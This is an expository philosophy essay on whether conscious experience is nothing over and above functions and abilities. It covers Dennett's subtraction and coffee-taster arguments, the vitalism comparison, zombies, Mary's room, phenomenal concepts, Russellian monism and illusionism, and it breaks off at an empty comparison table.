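Dennett (1996), in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, was answering Chalmers's claim that a full account of the functions would leave experience unexplained. Dennett thinks people wonder how a brain could be conscious precisely because consciousness does such remarkable things. He lists what impresses him about his own: his delight in some things and dismay at others, his distraction and concentration, his sinking feelings of foreboding, and the fantasies he can conjure up. A vivid memory of the death of someone he loved can move him to tears. He can't keep more than a few things in mind at once, or catch himself framing the words he says to himself. He then argues roughly as follows:

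1. What impresses him about his consciousness is features like these.
2. Each of them is the performance of some function, or shows a disposition to perform one.
3. He identifies them by what they do, and without that he wouldn't know what he was thinking about.
4. If we subtract them all, nothing is left except a conviction, which some people have, that there is an indescribable residue with no power to move, delight or annoy us, or to remind us of anything.
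5. So when scientists have explained the functions, nothing about consciousness remains to be explained.

The fourth step is appealing when we imagine the cook burning her hand on a pan. She snatches her hand away, swears, forgets the sauce, badly wants the feeling to stop, and is careful with pans for a week. If we take away these reactions one at a time, including the wish for it to stop and the thought that it hurts, she ends up calmly stirring the sauce with no idea that anything is wrong. It is then hard to say what pain she is still in.

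The argument is less convincing for colours and tastes. A tomato can look red to someone who wants nothing from it, and its look seems easy to separate from any reaction. Dennett had tried to undermine that impression eight years earlier.

### Two coffee tasters

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) imagines two men, Chase and Sanborn, who taste coffee for Maxwell House to make sure its flavour never changes. Both loved the coffee when they joined, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds and the coffee now tastes different to him.

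Either man could be wrong. Chase's experience may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed where they were. Sanborn may be misremembering, like someone who goes back to a childhood classroom and is surprised by how small the desks are. To see the difficulty in numbers, suppose that a man's liking for the coffee, L, is how good it tastes to him, Q, minus the standard he holds it to, S. If his liking has fallen by five points, then

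ΔL = ΔQ − ΔS = −5.

Chase believes that Q has stayed the same and S has risen by five. Sanborn believes that Q has fallen by five and S has stayed the same. Any other pair of changes that differs by five would produce the same loss of enjoyment.

Tests could provide some evidence. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes ago, we needn't take his word about how it tasted six years ago. Physiologists might find damage close to Sanborn's taste buds. Dennett accepts that such evidence could support one of the extreme stories, but thinks it could not settle the cases in between, because whatever the men say or do reflects both factors together. Introspection has the same limitation, because Chase's judgement that the taste hasn't changed is itself a reaction to the taste.

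Dennett makes the problem harder by supposing that a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. In time Chase adapts completely, calling sugar sweet again and no longer wanting gravy on his ice cream. Physiologists trace the change to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. His tastes may still be scrambled, with his memories now altered to match them, or the comparison may happen before the experience and restore the old tastes. According to Dennett, the physiological facts fit both explanations, and Chase can't tell which is true either.

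Chase could avoid the problem by agreeing with his wife, who tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. Beer drinkers often say something similar, that they would never have gone on drinking beer if it still tasted the way the first sip did. But then the taste depends partly on how a person reacts to it, so it isn't an *intrinsic* property, one that something has regardless of its relations to anything else. If the taste is instead separate from Chase's reactions, he has no direct knowledge of whether it has changed. Either way, he has to give up something that philosophers have traditionally said about qualia.

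Dennett concludes that there are no qualia, if qualia are properties of experience that are indescribable, intrinsic, private and directly known. He accepts that experience is real and has properties, which he explains as dispositions in his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*. There he tells an imaginary objector called Otto that when Otto points inwardly to what he calls his quale, he is picking out a "complex of dispositions" of his own. On this view, the taste of coffee to Chase would be the power of an inner state to make him recognise the coffee, compare it with other drinks, remember Maxwell House and push the cup away.

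Such a complex could seem simple and impossible to describe. Spies once tore a Jell-O box in two so that two agents who had never met could recognise each other by fitting the halves together. The torn edge is so intricate that the only practical way to describe its shape is as the one that fits the other half. Dennett thinks the taste of coffee is much the same, because people can describe it only as whatever their own taste detector responds to. Training can reveal some of the hidden detail. When you pluck the lowest string of a guitar, the note may sound like a single thing. But if you then pluck the string while touching it lightly at the octave, you hear a higher note, and when you pluck it open again, you can hear that higher note inside the first.

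The tasters are a good argument against the idea that people know their qualia infallibly, but a weaker one against the existence of experience. Chase may have no idea whether his coffee tastes the way it did six years ago, but it doesn't follow that it tastes of nothing now. Dennett expects people to reply that they at least know how it is with them *right now*, and he asks what the point of this knowledge is if nothing follows from it about Chase or Sanborn. But it may follow that there is a taste to explain. Chalmers needs only that to ask his question, and Schwitzgebel's definition by examples doesn't require experience to be intrinsic or private either.

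### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers notes that Dennett spends only about a paragraph on the subtraction argument, and that the paragraph reports what Dennett finds when he looks inward. When Chalmers looks inward, he finds things that aren't on Dennett's list. Being able to cry at a memory is striking, he says, but the grief and his whole visual field are more obvious. He also doubts that everything on the list is purely a matter of function. A feeling of foreboding makes people hesitate and look over their shoulders, but the two sides disagree about whether the feeling consists in such effects.

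Chalmers suspects that Dennett examines himself as an outside observer would. Such an observer sees mostly a person's reactions and abilities, and anyone who begins with those will find only functions, so the argument would assume its conclusion. Dennett could make the same charge against Chalmers, who begins by counting experience as a separate thing to explain. Chalmers partly concedes this, but answers that most people start where he does. In informal surveys, he says, a large majority said that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, where Dennett taught. Such surveys show that Dennett's view is the more surprising one, and he has often called it radical himself, but they don't show who is right.

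Another reply from Chalmers doesn't depend on introspection. He thinks that even if Dennett is right that nothing is left when we subtract the functions, it doesn't follow that consciousness is only those functions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has hue, saturation and brightness. If we take away the hue, perhaps nothing that matters to how the colour looks is left, but that wouldn't show that colour is only hue, because it also has saturation and brightness.

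Dennett argues that nothing is left of an experience once the abilities are taken away. If his argument works, it shows that there is no experience without the abilities, but experience could still be something more than them. A candle flame goes out when the oxygen is taken away, yet the flame is more than oxygen. To show that experience is nothing over and above the abilities, a reductionist must also show that abilities of the right sort cannot exist without experience.

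The third step has a similar gap. Dennett says that he couldn't identify his mental states without knowing what they do. That may be true, but what we identify a thing by need not be the thing itself, as when a woman recognises her neighbour by his cough. Chalmers says that Dennett has shown at most that function is essential to identifying an experience. If Dennett means that function is *all* we are aware of, he is denying what his opponents think they know best, and he needs a separate argument for that.

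### "And then what happens?"

Dennett returned to the subject in 2018 with what he calls the hard question: when something enters consciousness, what does this cause, enable or change? He complains that researchers usually stop too early, following signals inward from the eye until the results reach "consciousness" and leaving the rest to introspection. He thinks that if they kept asking what happens next, they would end up explaining everything that people had credited to experience.

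Dennett points out that the eye turns light into nerve signals and that nothing in the brain turns those signals back into colours. He calls this imaginary second step *double transduction*. Since it doesn't happen, there is no inner screen on which red could appear. The brain represents a tomato as red without anything in the brain being red, much as the word "red" can be printed in black. He therefore sees no place for qualia if they are properties that brain activity has, rather than properties it represents.

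Dennett illustrates what could take their place with TeX, the typesetting program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. TeX puts "glue" between words, which stretches or shrinks until each line fits the page. The glue is only a set of instructions for calculating spaces. Knuth didn't have to make it shiny or smelly, because it needed only the properties useful for typesetting. If people want to say there is paint in the mind, he is willing to call it virtual paint, provided they can say what it does.

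The hard question suggests a way to repair the subtraction argument. Dennett doesn't set it out in steps, but it could go like this:

1. If people can notice, remember or describe some feature of their experience, that feature makes a difference to what happens next.
2. A full account of the functions covers everything that makes such a difference.
3. So a full account of the functions covers every feature of experience that people can notice, remember or describe.
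4. Nobody has reason to believe in a feature of experience that people can't notice, remember or describe.
5. So nobody has reason to believe in a feature that such an account leaves out.

This version doesn't rely on Dennett's introspection. It also avoids Rosenberg's objection, because it doesn't infer what something is from what happens when we remove something else. It is hardest to answer for those who, like Edelman, hold that experience has no effects, since they already had trouble explaining why anyone should trust what people say about experience.

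The second premise is the weak point. An account of functions may *mention* everything that has effects without saying what those things are. A detective can know everything a burglar did without knowing who he was. Identity materialists can therefore accept that the look of red has effects and add that it is a particular brain process. Listing what the process does would not tell us its nature. Chalmers would also reject the first premise in some forms, because he thinks we know about experience by having it, not by tracking its influence. In his view, experience itself needs explaining, and nobody proposed it to explain behaviour.

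So Dennett can't use the subtraction to prove that experience consists of abilities. The argument doesn't refute the view that experience has effects, whether as a brain process or as a further cause.

### Was there ever a hard problem of life?

In his other main argument, Dennett compares Chalmers to an imagined vitalist, someone who believes that living things need something that ordinary matter lacks. The vitalist concedes to a group of molecular biologists that they may one day explain reproduction, growth, metabolism, self-repair and defence against disease. But these, he says, are the easy problems. The hard one is life itself, because we can imagine something that did all this and still wasn't alive. Dennett answers that the vitalist only thinks he can imagine such a thing, and asks why Chalmers is in a better position when he says the same about experience.

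Dennett also imagines someone who proposes adding cuteness to physics as a basic property, next to mass and charge, as Chalmers proposes to do with experience. Anyone can see that some things are cute, this person argues, though it is hard to say why. Dennett thinks this proposal is even worse than vitalism. Vitalists at least had independent facts to explain, such as metabolism and reproduction, and their theory collapsed when biologists explained those facts without it. A believer in basic cuteness has only the conviction that some things are cute, and Dennett thinks Chalmers likewise has only the conviction that there is experience.

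Chalmers answers that life and experience raise different questions. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms alone could make a system grow, adapt and reproduce, and biologists removed the doubt by finding the mechanisms. In the case of experience, nobody doubts that mechanisms can discriminate and report. According to Chalmers, there was never a distinct hard problem of life, even for vitalists, and Dennett had to imagine a vitalist who argued that way because he could not have found a real one. Chalmers says that explaining cuteness means explaining how cute creatures look and behave and our experience of them as cute, and that if something seems to be left out, it is the experience.

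This is a claim about history, so we can check it. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, shows that the word "vitalism" covered a loose group of views. One was that only living tissue could make the chemicals found in living things. Friedrich Wöhler's artificial production of urea in 1828 counted against this view, but some chemists still held it. Jöns Jakob Berzelius suggested that urea was not fully organic, and others pointed out that Wöhler had got one of his ingredients from an animal's horn. Hermann Kolbe removed that objection in 1845 by making acetic acid from purely inorganic materials. The dispute was about what chemists could make without using anything from living things, so laboratory work could settle it.

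The embryologist Hans Driesch also seems to fit Chalmers's description. Wilhelm Roux had killed one of the two cells of a dividing frog egg and found that the other grew into half an embryo, as expected if each cell contained the machinery for its own part of the body. In 1891 Driesch instead separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller sea urchin. According to *Driesch, Hans Adolf Eduard (1867–1941)*, an encyclopedia entry, he held on to a machine theory of development for some years, but by 1899 he thought he could prove that no such theory would work, and he concluded that an immaterial factor, which he called an *entelechy*, must be guiding the cells. He was wrong, but he was asking what makes the cells develop as they do. The anatomist Xavier Bichat and the chemist Justus Liebig likewise believed in vital forces that acted in the body somewhat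 as gravity acts elsewhere.

But vitalists also had arguments that look more like Chalmers's own. LaPorte cites L. R. Wheeler, who in 1939 gave the existence of consciousness as one of his main reasons for accepting vitalism, and Driesch, who appealed to free will. Biologists mostly stopped discussing the argument from consciousness without having answered it by discovering mechanisms, and philosophers took it up under another name. This part of the history doesn't help Dennett, because the vitalists' question about consciousness is the one he and Chalmers are arguing about.

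A better candidate for the missing vitalist is Nehemiah Grew, an English botanist who published his *Cosmologia Sacra* in 1701. According to Garrett's *Vitalism and Teleology in the Natural Philosophy of Nehemiah Grew* (2003), Grew held that life itself is incorporeal, rather than a property added to matter, and that the atoms of a body aren't the right sort of thing to be alive. That comes close to saying that life is something more than what living things do. But Grew also gave his vital principle the role of directing matter towards its ends, and he doesn't seem to have believed in a creature that did everything living things do without being alive.

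The emergentists of the 1920s came closer in another way. Garrett's chapter in Normandin and Wolfe's collection describes a three-way debate between emergentists, materialists, and vitalists such as Driesch. The emergentists accepted that every physical event has a physical cause, but held that life was something new that nobody could have predicted from a description of the matter and its laws. C. Lloyd Morgan liked to say that people should accept its emergence with "natural piety", since it could not be explained any further. Chalmers says much the same about basic laws that connect brains with experience. Still, the emergentists insisted that life affected how matter moved, and they worried about how to reconcile this with physics.

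Chalmers is therefore right about the best-known vitalists, but goes too far when he says there was never any trace of a further problem. *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness* (Garrett, 2006) defends Dennett's comparison against Chalmers and recommends scepticism. The history is a reason for caution, because able scientists have mistaken the limits of their knowledge for limits on what matter can do. Driesch even thought he had a proof. But his mistake was to predict that mechanisms would fail at a task, and Chalmers makes no such prediction.

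Dennett could reply that real vitalists are irrelevant, because he is only asking what makes Chalmers's reasoning better than the imaginary vitalist's. Chalmers's answer is that we know living things by observing what they are made of and what they do, so we never had any reason to believe in a further property of being alive, whereas we know experience by having it. The comparison with life therefore works only if we also know our own experience just through what it does. To show this, Dennett has to return to the arguments about coffee and subtraction.

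### Where pain begins

If experience is a complex of abilities, illness should be able to remove some parts of it and leave others. Dennett describes a patient who could match and sort colours without error, and could say from memory what colour a named object was, but could not name a colour he was shown. He didn't realise anything was wrong. Another patient, a woman, complained that colours looked "drained out" and had to ask her husband what to wear. Dennett asks which abilities a person must keep to still experience colour, and doubts that our ordinary idea of experience contains an answer.

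Something similar happens with life. A virus carries genes and evolves, but can't reproduce without a host's cells. Biologists may still disagree about whether to call it alive, and no experiment would settle the matter, because they already know what the virus does. Jacy Reese Anthis thinks we should treat consciousness the same way. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness semanticism* (2022), he would let people keep the word but have scientists study particular capacities, such as sensory discrimination, report and the evaluation of things as good or bad.

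Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of wild animals and insects, applies this line of thought to ethics. In his essay *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, he suggests that we stop dividing the world into conscious and unconscious things and look instead at what physical systems are like and what they can do. Suppose a beetle pulls away from a hot surface and later avoids the place, but goes on eating with a crushed leg without protecting it. Researchers can find out more about its nerves, what it learns and whether it will give up food to escape heat. Once they know these things, Tomasik thinks, whether the beetle is *really* in pain is partly a question of what we decide to count as pain. Reductionists who accept the workspace theory can say the same about animal consciousness in general.

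Dennett's hard question, about what happens after something enters consciousness, gives one way to compare a beetle with a person. When the cook becomes conscious of a burn, she may curse, make a joke, remember her grandmother's kitchen, decide to buy a better pan, or do almost anything else. Dennett suggests that an invertebrate may be able to do little more than feed, fight, flee and mate. If being conscious means having many such possibilities, insects have a little consciousness and people have a lot. But a creature with few options can still try desperately to get away, and someone who cares about pain may think that this matters more than how many options it has.

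Moral concern then has to attach to processes that come in degrees. Suppose we decide that a burn to a beetle matters a thousandth as much as a similar burn to a person. A fire that burns a million beetles is then as bad, in that respect, as one that burns a thousand people. A property dualist who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that beetles feel anything, and that their pain would be as bad as ours, gets the same figure by multiplying. But the dualist thinks that either a million beetles are suffering or none are, and wants to know which. Someone who agrees with Tomasik thinks that the fire involves a million small instances of something that matters slightly, and that "a thousandth" expresses a judgement about what to care about. Learning more about what beetles do could change that judgement, but it could not show that the number was wrong in the way a measurement can be.

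Many people will object that pain is a fact, not a matter of classification. If the cook's friends agreed to stop using the word "pain" for burns, her hand would hurt just as much. Similarly, if there is something it is like to be a beetle with a crushed leg, that is bad for the beetle whether or not anyone counts it as pain.

Tomasik can agree about the cook. Changing a word doesn't change what goes on in her, and hers is a clear case on any sensible use of "pain", just as a dog is clearly alive however we classify viruses. He can also say that the facts about the beetle don't depend on us, and that we decide only where the boundary of "pain" lies. The objection is harder to answer for creatures near that boundary. Even a pain so faint that one hardly knows whether to call it a pain is a feeling, and it is difficult to make sense of a state halfway between being felt and not being felt.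 If no such state is possible, then the beetle either feels something or doesn't, whatever we decide.

A reductionist has to say that our difficulty in imagining such a state is a fact about us. That isn't absurd, since people coming round from an anaesthetic usually can't say when experience began, though this may only be because they remember it badly. But accepting the reductionist's claim means giving up a belief about the suffering of others that most people hold firmly, and neither the coffee tasters nor the history of vitalism gives them enough reason to give it up.

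## Arguments that the abilities leave experience out

Dennett's subtraction argument leaves open whether a creature could have the abilities without the experience. His opponents argue that one could, and they usually begin with the zombie thought experiment.

### Zombies

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) imagines a twin who is physically identical to him and behaves exactly as he does. The twin perceives the trees outside the window and can say that he is eating chocolate, but nothing looks or tastes any way to him. Hollywood zombies, by contrast, have little self-control or insight but may well experience something when they eat their victims.

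For the cook's abilities, the argument goes like this:

1. We can conceive of a creature that has all the cook's abilities but no experience.
2. If we can conceive of such a creature, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, experience is something over and above the abilities.
4. So experience is something over and above the abilities.

The creature needn't be made of flesh. Chalmers borrows an example from Block in which the people of China run a robot body, each doing the job of one neuron and passing signals by radio. Chalmers suspects that this system would be conscious, but he thinks one can deny this without contradiction. If so, replacing the people with real neurons adds nothing that would make the denial contradictory. So we can also conceive of a complete physical duplicate of the cook with no experience, and the same steps then lead to the conclusion that experience is something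 beyond the physical.

Reductionists have to resist both versions. Identity materialists who equate seeing red with a particular brain process have to resist only the version about physical duplicates, because the robot in the other version lacks that process.

Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, denies that anyone really conceives of zombies. He thinks people imagine a creature with fewer abilities than ours without noticing. For example, they may be tempted to think that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but wouldn't be upset by memories of the pain, an idea he says he has tested on his students. But a zombie by definition does whatever we do, so it would also complain about the burn and dread the next one. Dennett calls a zombie that can reflect on its own states a *zimbo*. Zimboes believe that they are in pain and wonder why pain has to hurt. If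 the difference someone imagines between people and zombies would also distinguish zimboes from simpler zombies, they have only imagined a simpler zombie.

He compares consciousness to health, which isn't a part that one could take out of a body while everything in it went on working properly. Someone who overlooked this might say that something unhealthy could in principle do anything a healthy person does, such as climb Everest, and might then wonder what health is for.

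A careful defender of zombies can pass Dennett's test, although it does expose careless descriptions. Chalmers gives his zombie twin every report and reflection, and still finds no contradiction. He says that anyone who denies that zombies are conceivable should show the contradiction, as should anyone who denies that a mile-high unicycle is conceivable. We can show a contradiction in the idea of an unhealthy person whose body works properly, because that is largely what being healthy means. Dennett cannot show one for zombies in this way, because he has no definition of experience that his opponents would accept.

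Still, people can be wrong about what they have imagined. In an example from Chalmers, someone tries to imagine that Fermat's last theorem is false by picturing mathematicians announcing a counterexample. The theorem is true, so he has really imagined mathematicians making a mistake. Someone who pictures a zombie may similarly be picturing a conscious creature and adding "but it feels nothing". To rule this out we would need to know what experience is, so the zombie argument can't do much to persuade a reductionist.

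### Conceivable but impossible

Identity materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They appeal to Kripke's work on identity. Since water is H₂O, nothing could be water without being H₂O, although people once conceived of it as an element. Papineau (2003), in *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk*, thinks the same holds for pain. If pain is a certain kind of activity in neurons, any creature with that activity is in pain, even if we can conceive of one that isn't.

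Chalmers replies that people who conceive of water without H₂O are conceiving of a possible world where some other liquid fills the rivers, and their only mistake is to call that liquid water. Nobody can make the same mistake about pain, because whatever feels like pain *is* pain. Chalmers also thinks that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out from what the rivers contain that water is H₂O, but couldn't work out that a certain brain process is pain. Identity materialists would have to accept this second identity without deriving it from anything more basic. Elsewhere in science, he says, a connection that nobody can derive is a law of nature, and laws connect distinct things.

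Papineau answers that consciousness isn't the only thing we can't deduce from the physical facts. Suppose those facts include the hair colour of everyone who has ever lived. You still couldn't deduce that Tully had brown hair unless you knew which of those people was Tully, and you can use the name without knowing how to pick him out. Nobody concludes from this that Tully was non-physical. Chalmers could reply that the physical facts also include how people have used the name, which can be traced back to a particular Roman. But then they also include which brain process leads the cook to think "this feeling", and Papineau can say that this process is the pain.

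Papineau admits that even convinced materialists, himself included, go on feeling that pain and neurons must be different things, whereas people who learn that Tully was Cicero don't go on wondering how the two could be the same man. He attributes this feeling to *phenomenal concepts*, which we use when we think of an experience by having or imagining it. The cook feels something a little like the burn when she recalls it in this way, but nothing hurts when she thinks about neurons, so that thought seems to leave the pain out. But thoughts usually leave out what they are about, in the sense that a thought about tomatoes contains no tomato.

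This reply explains why zombies would seem possible even if they were not, which weakens the inference that they are possible because we can conceive of them. Chalmers objects that explaining why people have an intuition doesn't show that it is wrong. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, objects that phenomenal concepts must present experiences as having a feel. If they presented pain only as "this something, whatever it is", nobody would find it puzzling that the something is physical. If they present it as having a feel, materialists still have to explain how a feel can be physical. Papineau can refuse to explain why pain is identical to a particular brain process, but then we will never know why that process hurts.

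### Mary sees red

Jackson's 1982 paper, which introduced Fred, also introduced Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she sees a ripe tomato. A real person rather like her is Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist who studied how colour vision works, though his own eyes lack the cells for it.

The argument is:

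1. Before she sees red, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. When she sees red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact that she did not know before.
4. So some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions in the argument. The most important here is the third premise's assumption that Mary gains information rather than an ability.

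The philosopher Laurence Nemirow rejected that assumption in his 1979 dissertation, and Lewis (1983) took up the idea in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*. Lewis admits that no lesson in physics or physiology will teach you what Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, tastes like. He says tasting it gives you abilities, which nobody should expect lessons to do. You can then recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether you would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. He uses "information" to mean something that rules out possibilities, as news of rain rules out a dry day, and he thinks tasting Vegemite rules nothing out. If it did, he says, materialists would have overlooked some facts and materialism would be defeated.

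Lewis describes a machine to show how someone could know everything about a pattern and still be unable to recognise it. One part of the machine stores facts and reasons about them. Another part scans patterns, makes a template of each, and compares later patterns with the template. The machine might have a full description of a pattern it has never scanned, but no template for it. Scanning the pattern would give the machine a template, and so the ability to recognise the pattern, but no new information. Lewis suggests that people may be rather like this.

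The machine shows that Mary *could* gain abilities without learning a fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that we still have to ask whether she does learn one, as we would have without the machine. Many people will say that she does, and that she can recognise red the next day *because* she learned what it looks like.

### Shades that Mary can't remember

In 1995 the philosopher Diana Raffman pointed out that people can tell some colours apart side by side but not from memory. The same thing happens with sounds. According to *Just noticeable differences*, people with absolute pitch can identify perhaps a hundred pitches but can tell thousands apart. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, gives the example of a customer in a paint shop who picks out a chip in the colour he wants for his flat, drops it into a pile of similar chips, and can't tell which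 one it was.

Suppose Mary goes to the same shop and holds up two chips in slightly different reds. While she looks at the left one, she knows what it is like to see exactly that shade. But if she were shown one of the chips alone a minute later, she couldn't say which it was, and if she tried to imagine the left one, she might imagine the right one instead. So she lacks the abilities on Lewis's list for that shade. If knowing what it is like to see the shade consisted in having those abilities, she wouldn't know what it is like even while looking at it.

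Raffman's argument, as Mandik reports it, targets the view that we experience only what our concepts can capture. Mandik defends that view by pointing out that people can combine ordinary concepts to describe very fine differences. Mary, for example, can think of the left chip as a slightly more orange red than the right one. This doesn't help Lewis much, because she could have had the same thought in her black-and-white room if someone had told her which two chips she was going to see.

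A better repair is to add discrimination to the list. While both chips are in front of her, Mary can say which is more orange and match either of them to a third. But if her eyes and brain were normal, she already had the capacity to tell reds apart when she was in the room, just as the cook has it when she is asleep. In the shop, Mary uses it for the first time. A reductionist should therefore say that knowing exactly how a shade looks while seeing it consists in using the ability to discriminate it together with many others. This fits Edelman's theory better than Lewis's. It also means that what Mary gains in the shop is an event and not an ability, and Jackson's supporters will say that this event is the experience. Lewis's reply still works for what she keeps afterward, such as knowledge of what red in general looks like.

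### Acquaintance

The philosopher Earl Conee thinks that Mary gains *acquaintance* with red, rather than a fact or an ability. The encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument* explains that, for Conee, to be acquainted with something is to be familiar with it in the most direct way a person can be, which for a quality means experiencing it. Similarly, you can know any number of facts about Lisbon but not know Lisbon until you go there.

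Conee's view easily accounts for the paint chips, since Mary is acquainted with each shade for as long as she looks at it. The view's implications for her knowledge after she leaves the shop are less clear, whereas abilities explain that knowledge well. Conee's view helps materialists in general more than it helps reductionists, because Mary has to be acquainted with something, and his reply doesn't show that it consists of abilities. An identity materialist can say that it is a brain process, which she has studied for years and now undergoes for the first time.

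Papineau would add that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, because she now has a phenomenal concept of it. In his supporting example, someone hands her a sheet of coloured paper without telling her what colour it is. She can now think about "that kind of experience", but he says she can't work out by reasoning alone what usually causes it or what effects it has. If so, her new concept isn't a functional one. A reductionist could reply that Mary knows in detail how each colour affects people, so she could identify the colour by watching her own reactions. But she would have to observe those reactions, and Papineau claims that she can't tell from the concept alone.

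Jackson has since become a materialist. According to Papineau, he still thinks that if materialism is true, all the facts about experience must follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone, but he now denies that Mary's case shows they don't. Papineau objects that Jackson should have kept his original view of Mary's case and dropped the requirement that the facts follow by reasoning alone.

### Structure and function

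Chalmers thinks that more physics would not have helped Mary, because of the kind of thing that physics describes. His argument, in a slightly expanded form, is:

1. Physical and functional accounts describe only structure and function, that is, how things are arranged, how they change and what they do to one another.
2. From facts about structure and function, only more facts about structure and function follow.
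3. Some facts about experience are not facts about structure and function.
4. So some facts about experience don't follow from physical and functional accounts.
5. If they don't follow, experience is something over and above what those accounts describe.
6. So experience is something over and above what those accounts describe.

To support the first premise, he points out that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new laws for how those structures change, but nothing of a different kind. To support the second, he points out that chemistry follows from physics, and biology from chemistry. The results can be surprising, but they are still complicated arrangements and patterns of behaviour.

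The philosopher Daniel Stoljar distinguishes several versions of the argument and thinks none of them works. Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have also found a problem with what counts as "structural", which Roelofs discusses in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*. Chalmers counts facts about space as structural, but he defines spatial words by the experiences that things in space cause. If "square" means something like "having the shape that normally causes experiences of squares", then a fact about a square table already implies something about experience, and the second premise is false. Roelofs thinks a small change to the premise solves the problem. That seems right, since a definition that mentions experience doesn't explain experience.

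Reductionists do better to reject the third premise. If red is a position in a space of discriminations, then facts about how red looks are facts about structure. Chalmers has no separate proof that they aren't. He relies on the same judgements that make zombies seem conceivable and make it seem that Mary learns something.

Some philosophers try to avoid the choice by explaining experience in terms of representation. They say that the cook's experience represents the tomato as red, and that we can explain how a brain represents things by what the brain does. Chalmers thinks this uses "represent" in two senses. In one sense, a system represents red if it responds to red things in suitable ways, and its functions explain how it does that. In the other, a person represents something as red if it looks red to her, and that is the experience we wanted to explain.

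### Does an ability need something underneath it?

One argument is that if every ability needs some underlying nature to explain it, abilities can't be all there is. Sugar can dissolve because of what its molecules are like, and a cook can tell red from green because of the cells in her eyes and brain. But the cook's case only shows that she has cells as well as abilities, which no reductionist denies.

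A cell's abilities depend on its molecules, and a molecule's on its particles, but physicists describe particles only by what they do. Mass, for example, is a tendency to resist acceleration. Russell noticed that this leaves out what the thing that resists is like in itself. If particles are nothing more than what they do, then the world consists of powers to affect other powers, and many people feel that something must *have* the powers.

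*Russellian monism* fills this gap by holding that the inner nature of basic physical things is either experience or a simpler property, which Chalmers calls protophenomenal, that makes up experience when combined in the right way. The view leaves the equations of physics unchanged. It also lets experience affect what people do, because physical causes get their powers from these inner natures. That is an advantage over Edelman's view that the conscious state does nothing. A zombie would share the structure of the cook's body but not its inner nature, so it wouldn't be a complete duplicate of her.

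Chalmers finds this view appealing, though he calls it speculative. One form of it implies that there is something it is like to be an electron. Its defenders also have to explain how a vast number of tiny natures could combine into one person's experience.

The main reply is that the most basic abilities may not need an underlying nature. A particle's mass, for example, may just be its tendency to resist acceleration. Chalmers acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this, and says that Russellian monism requires only that basic abilities *may* have an underlying nature. This keeps the view possible but gives us no reason to believe it. Even if something must underlie mass, it need not be related to experience. We would have a reason to connect the two only if we already accepted that experience is more than structure and function.

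### Illusionism

All these arguments assume that the cook's experiences have phenomenal properties, and Frankish rejects that assumption. He compares the positions in the debate to three responses to someone who seems to move objects by thought alone. Dualists and Russellian monists are like people who would revise physics, identity materialists are like people who would try to explain the power by known forces, and Frankish is like someone who would look for the trick.

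Frankish agrees that phenomenal properties, as people usually conceive of them, would be very hard to explain physically. He takes this as evidence that they don't exist, because something that resists explanation and appears from only one point of view is usually an illusion. He borrows an example from Humphrey, in which an awkwardly shaped object looks like an impossible solid triangle when seen from exactly the right angle. He thinks introspection gives us a similarly misleading view of our own brain states.

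He also turns the zombie argument against the people who use it. The cook's zombie twin would insist just as firmly that tomatoes look a certain way to her, and the same physical processes would cause her to say it. So the cook's claim is no evidence that she has anything her twin lacks. Chalmers accepts that the twin would say this, but he thinks the cook's evidence is the experience itself. He also thinks the experience is part of her belief about it, so her twin doesn't have the same belief. Frankish replies that the cook has to represent her experience to think about it, remember it or tell anyone about it, and a representation can be wrong.

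Frankish thinks we are all zombies in the technical sense, since on his view nobody has phenomenal properties. But he thinks we still have an inner life, which for him means being aware of our own states in a way that makes them seem to have such properties, and the cook's twin has this awareness too.

The philosopher John Searle argues that an illusion of consciousness is impossible, because with consciousness the appearance is the reality. An object can look like an impossible triangle without being one, but if it seems to the cook that her hand hurts, it does hurt. Frankish answers that "seems" can mean two things. If it means that she has a painful feeling, Searle is right, but only because he has assumed that there is a feeling. Illusionists mean that her brain represents her as having a painful feeling, which they say it can do even if she has no such feeling.

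The answer is consistent but hard to believe when your own hand is on the pan. In *Not Disillusioned*, also from 2016, Frankish discusses François Kammerer's attempt to explain why. People easily understand that a stick that looks bent in water may be straight, but they can hardly make sense of only seeming to be in pain. Kammerer suggests that we are born with a theory of mind that explains how things appear to us by the properties of our experiences. If so, when we try to think of an experience as a mere appearance, we automatically think of another experience. This would explain why illusionism seems absurd even if it is true. Illusionists would still have to explain how a representation with no feel could convince the cook that her hand hurts, and Frankish admits that they have no detailed account yet.

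### Which premise each position rejects

Chalmers points out that these arguments all move from a gap in what we can explain, conceive or deduce to the conclusion that there is a gap in the world. Reductionists deny the first gap, and identity materialists deny that the second follows from it. Someone who isn't persuaded by one of the arguments therefore has little reason to be persuaded by the others. In the table, the zombie is a physical duplicate of the cook. The Russellian monist's answers are given on the assumption that inner natures count as physical. If inner natures don't count as physical, Russellian monists can accept every premise.

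| Position | Zombies | Mary | Structure and function |
|---|---|---|---|
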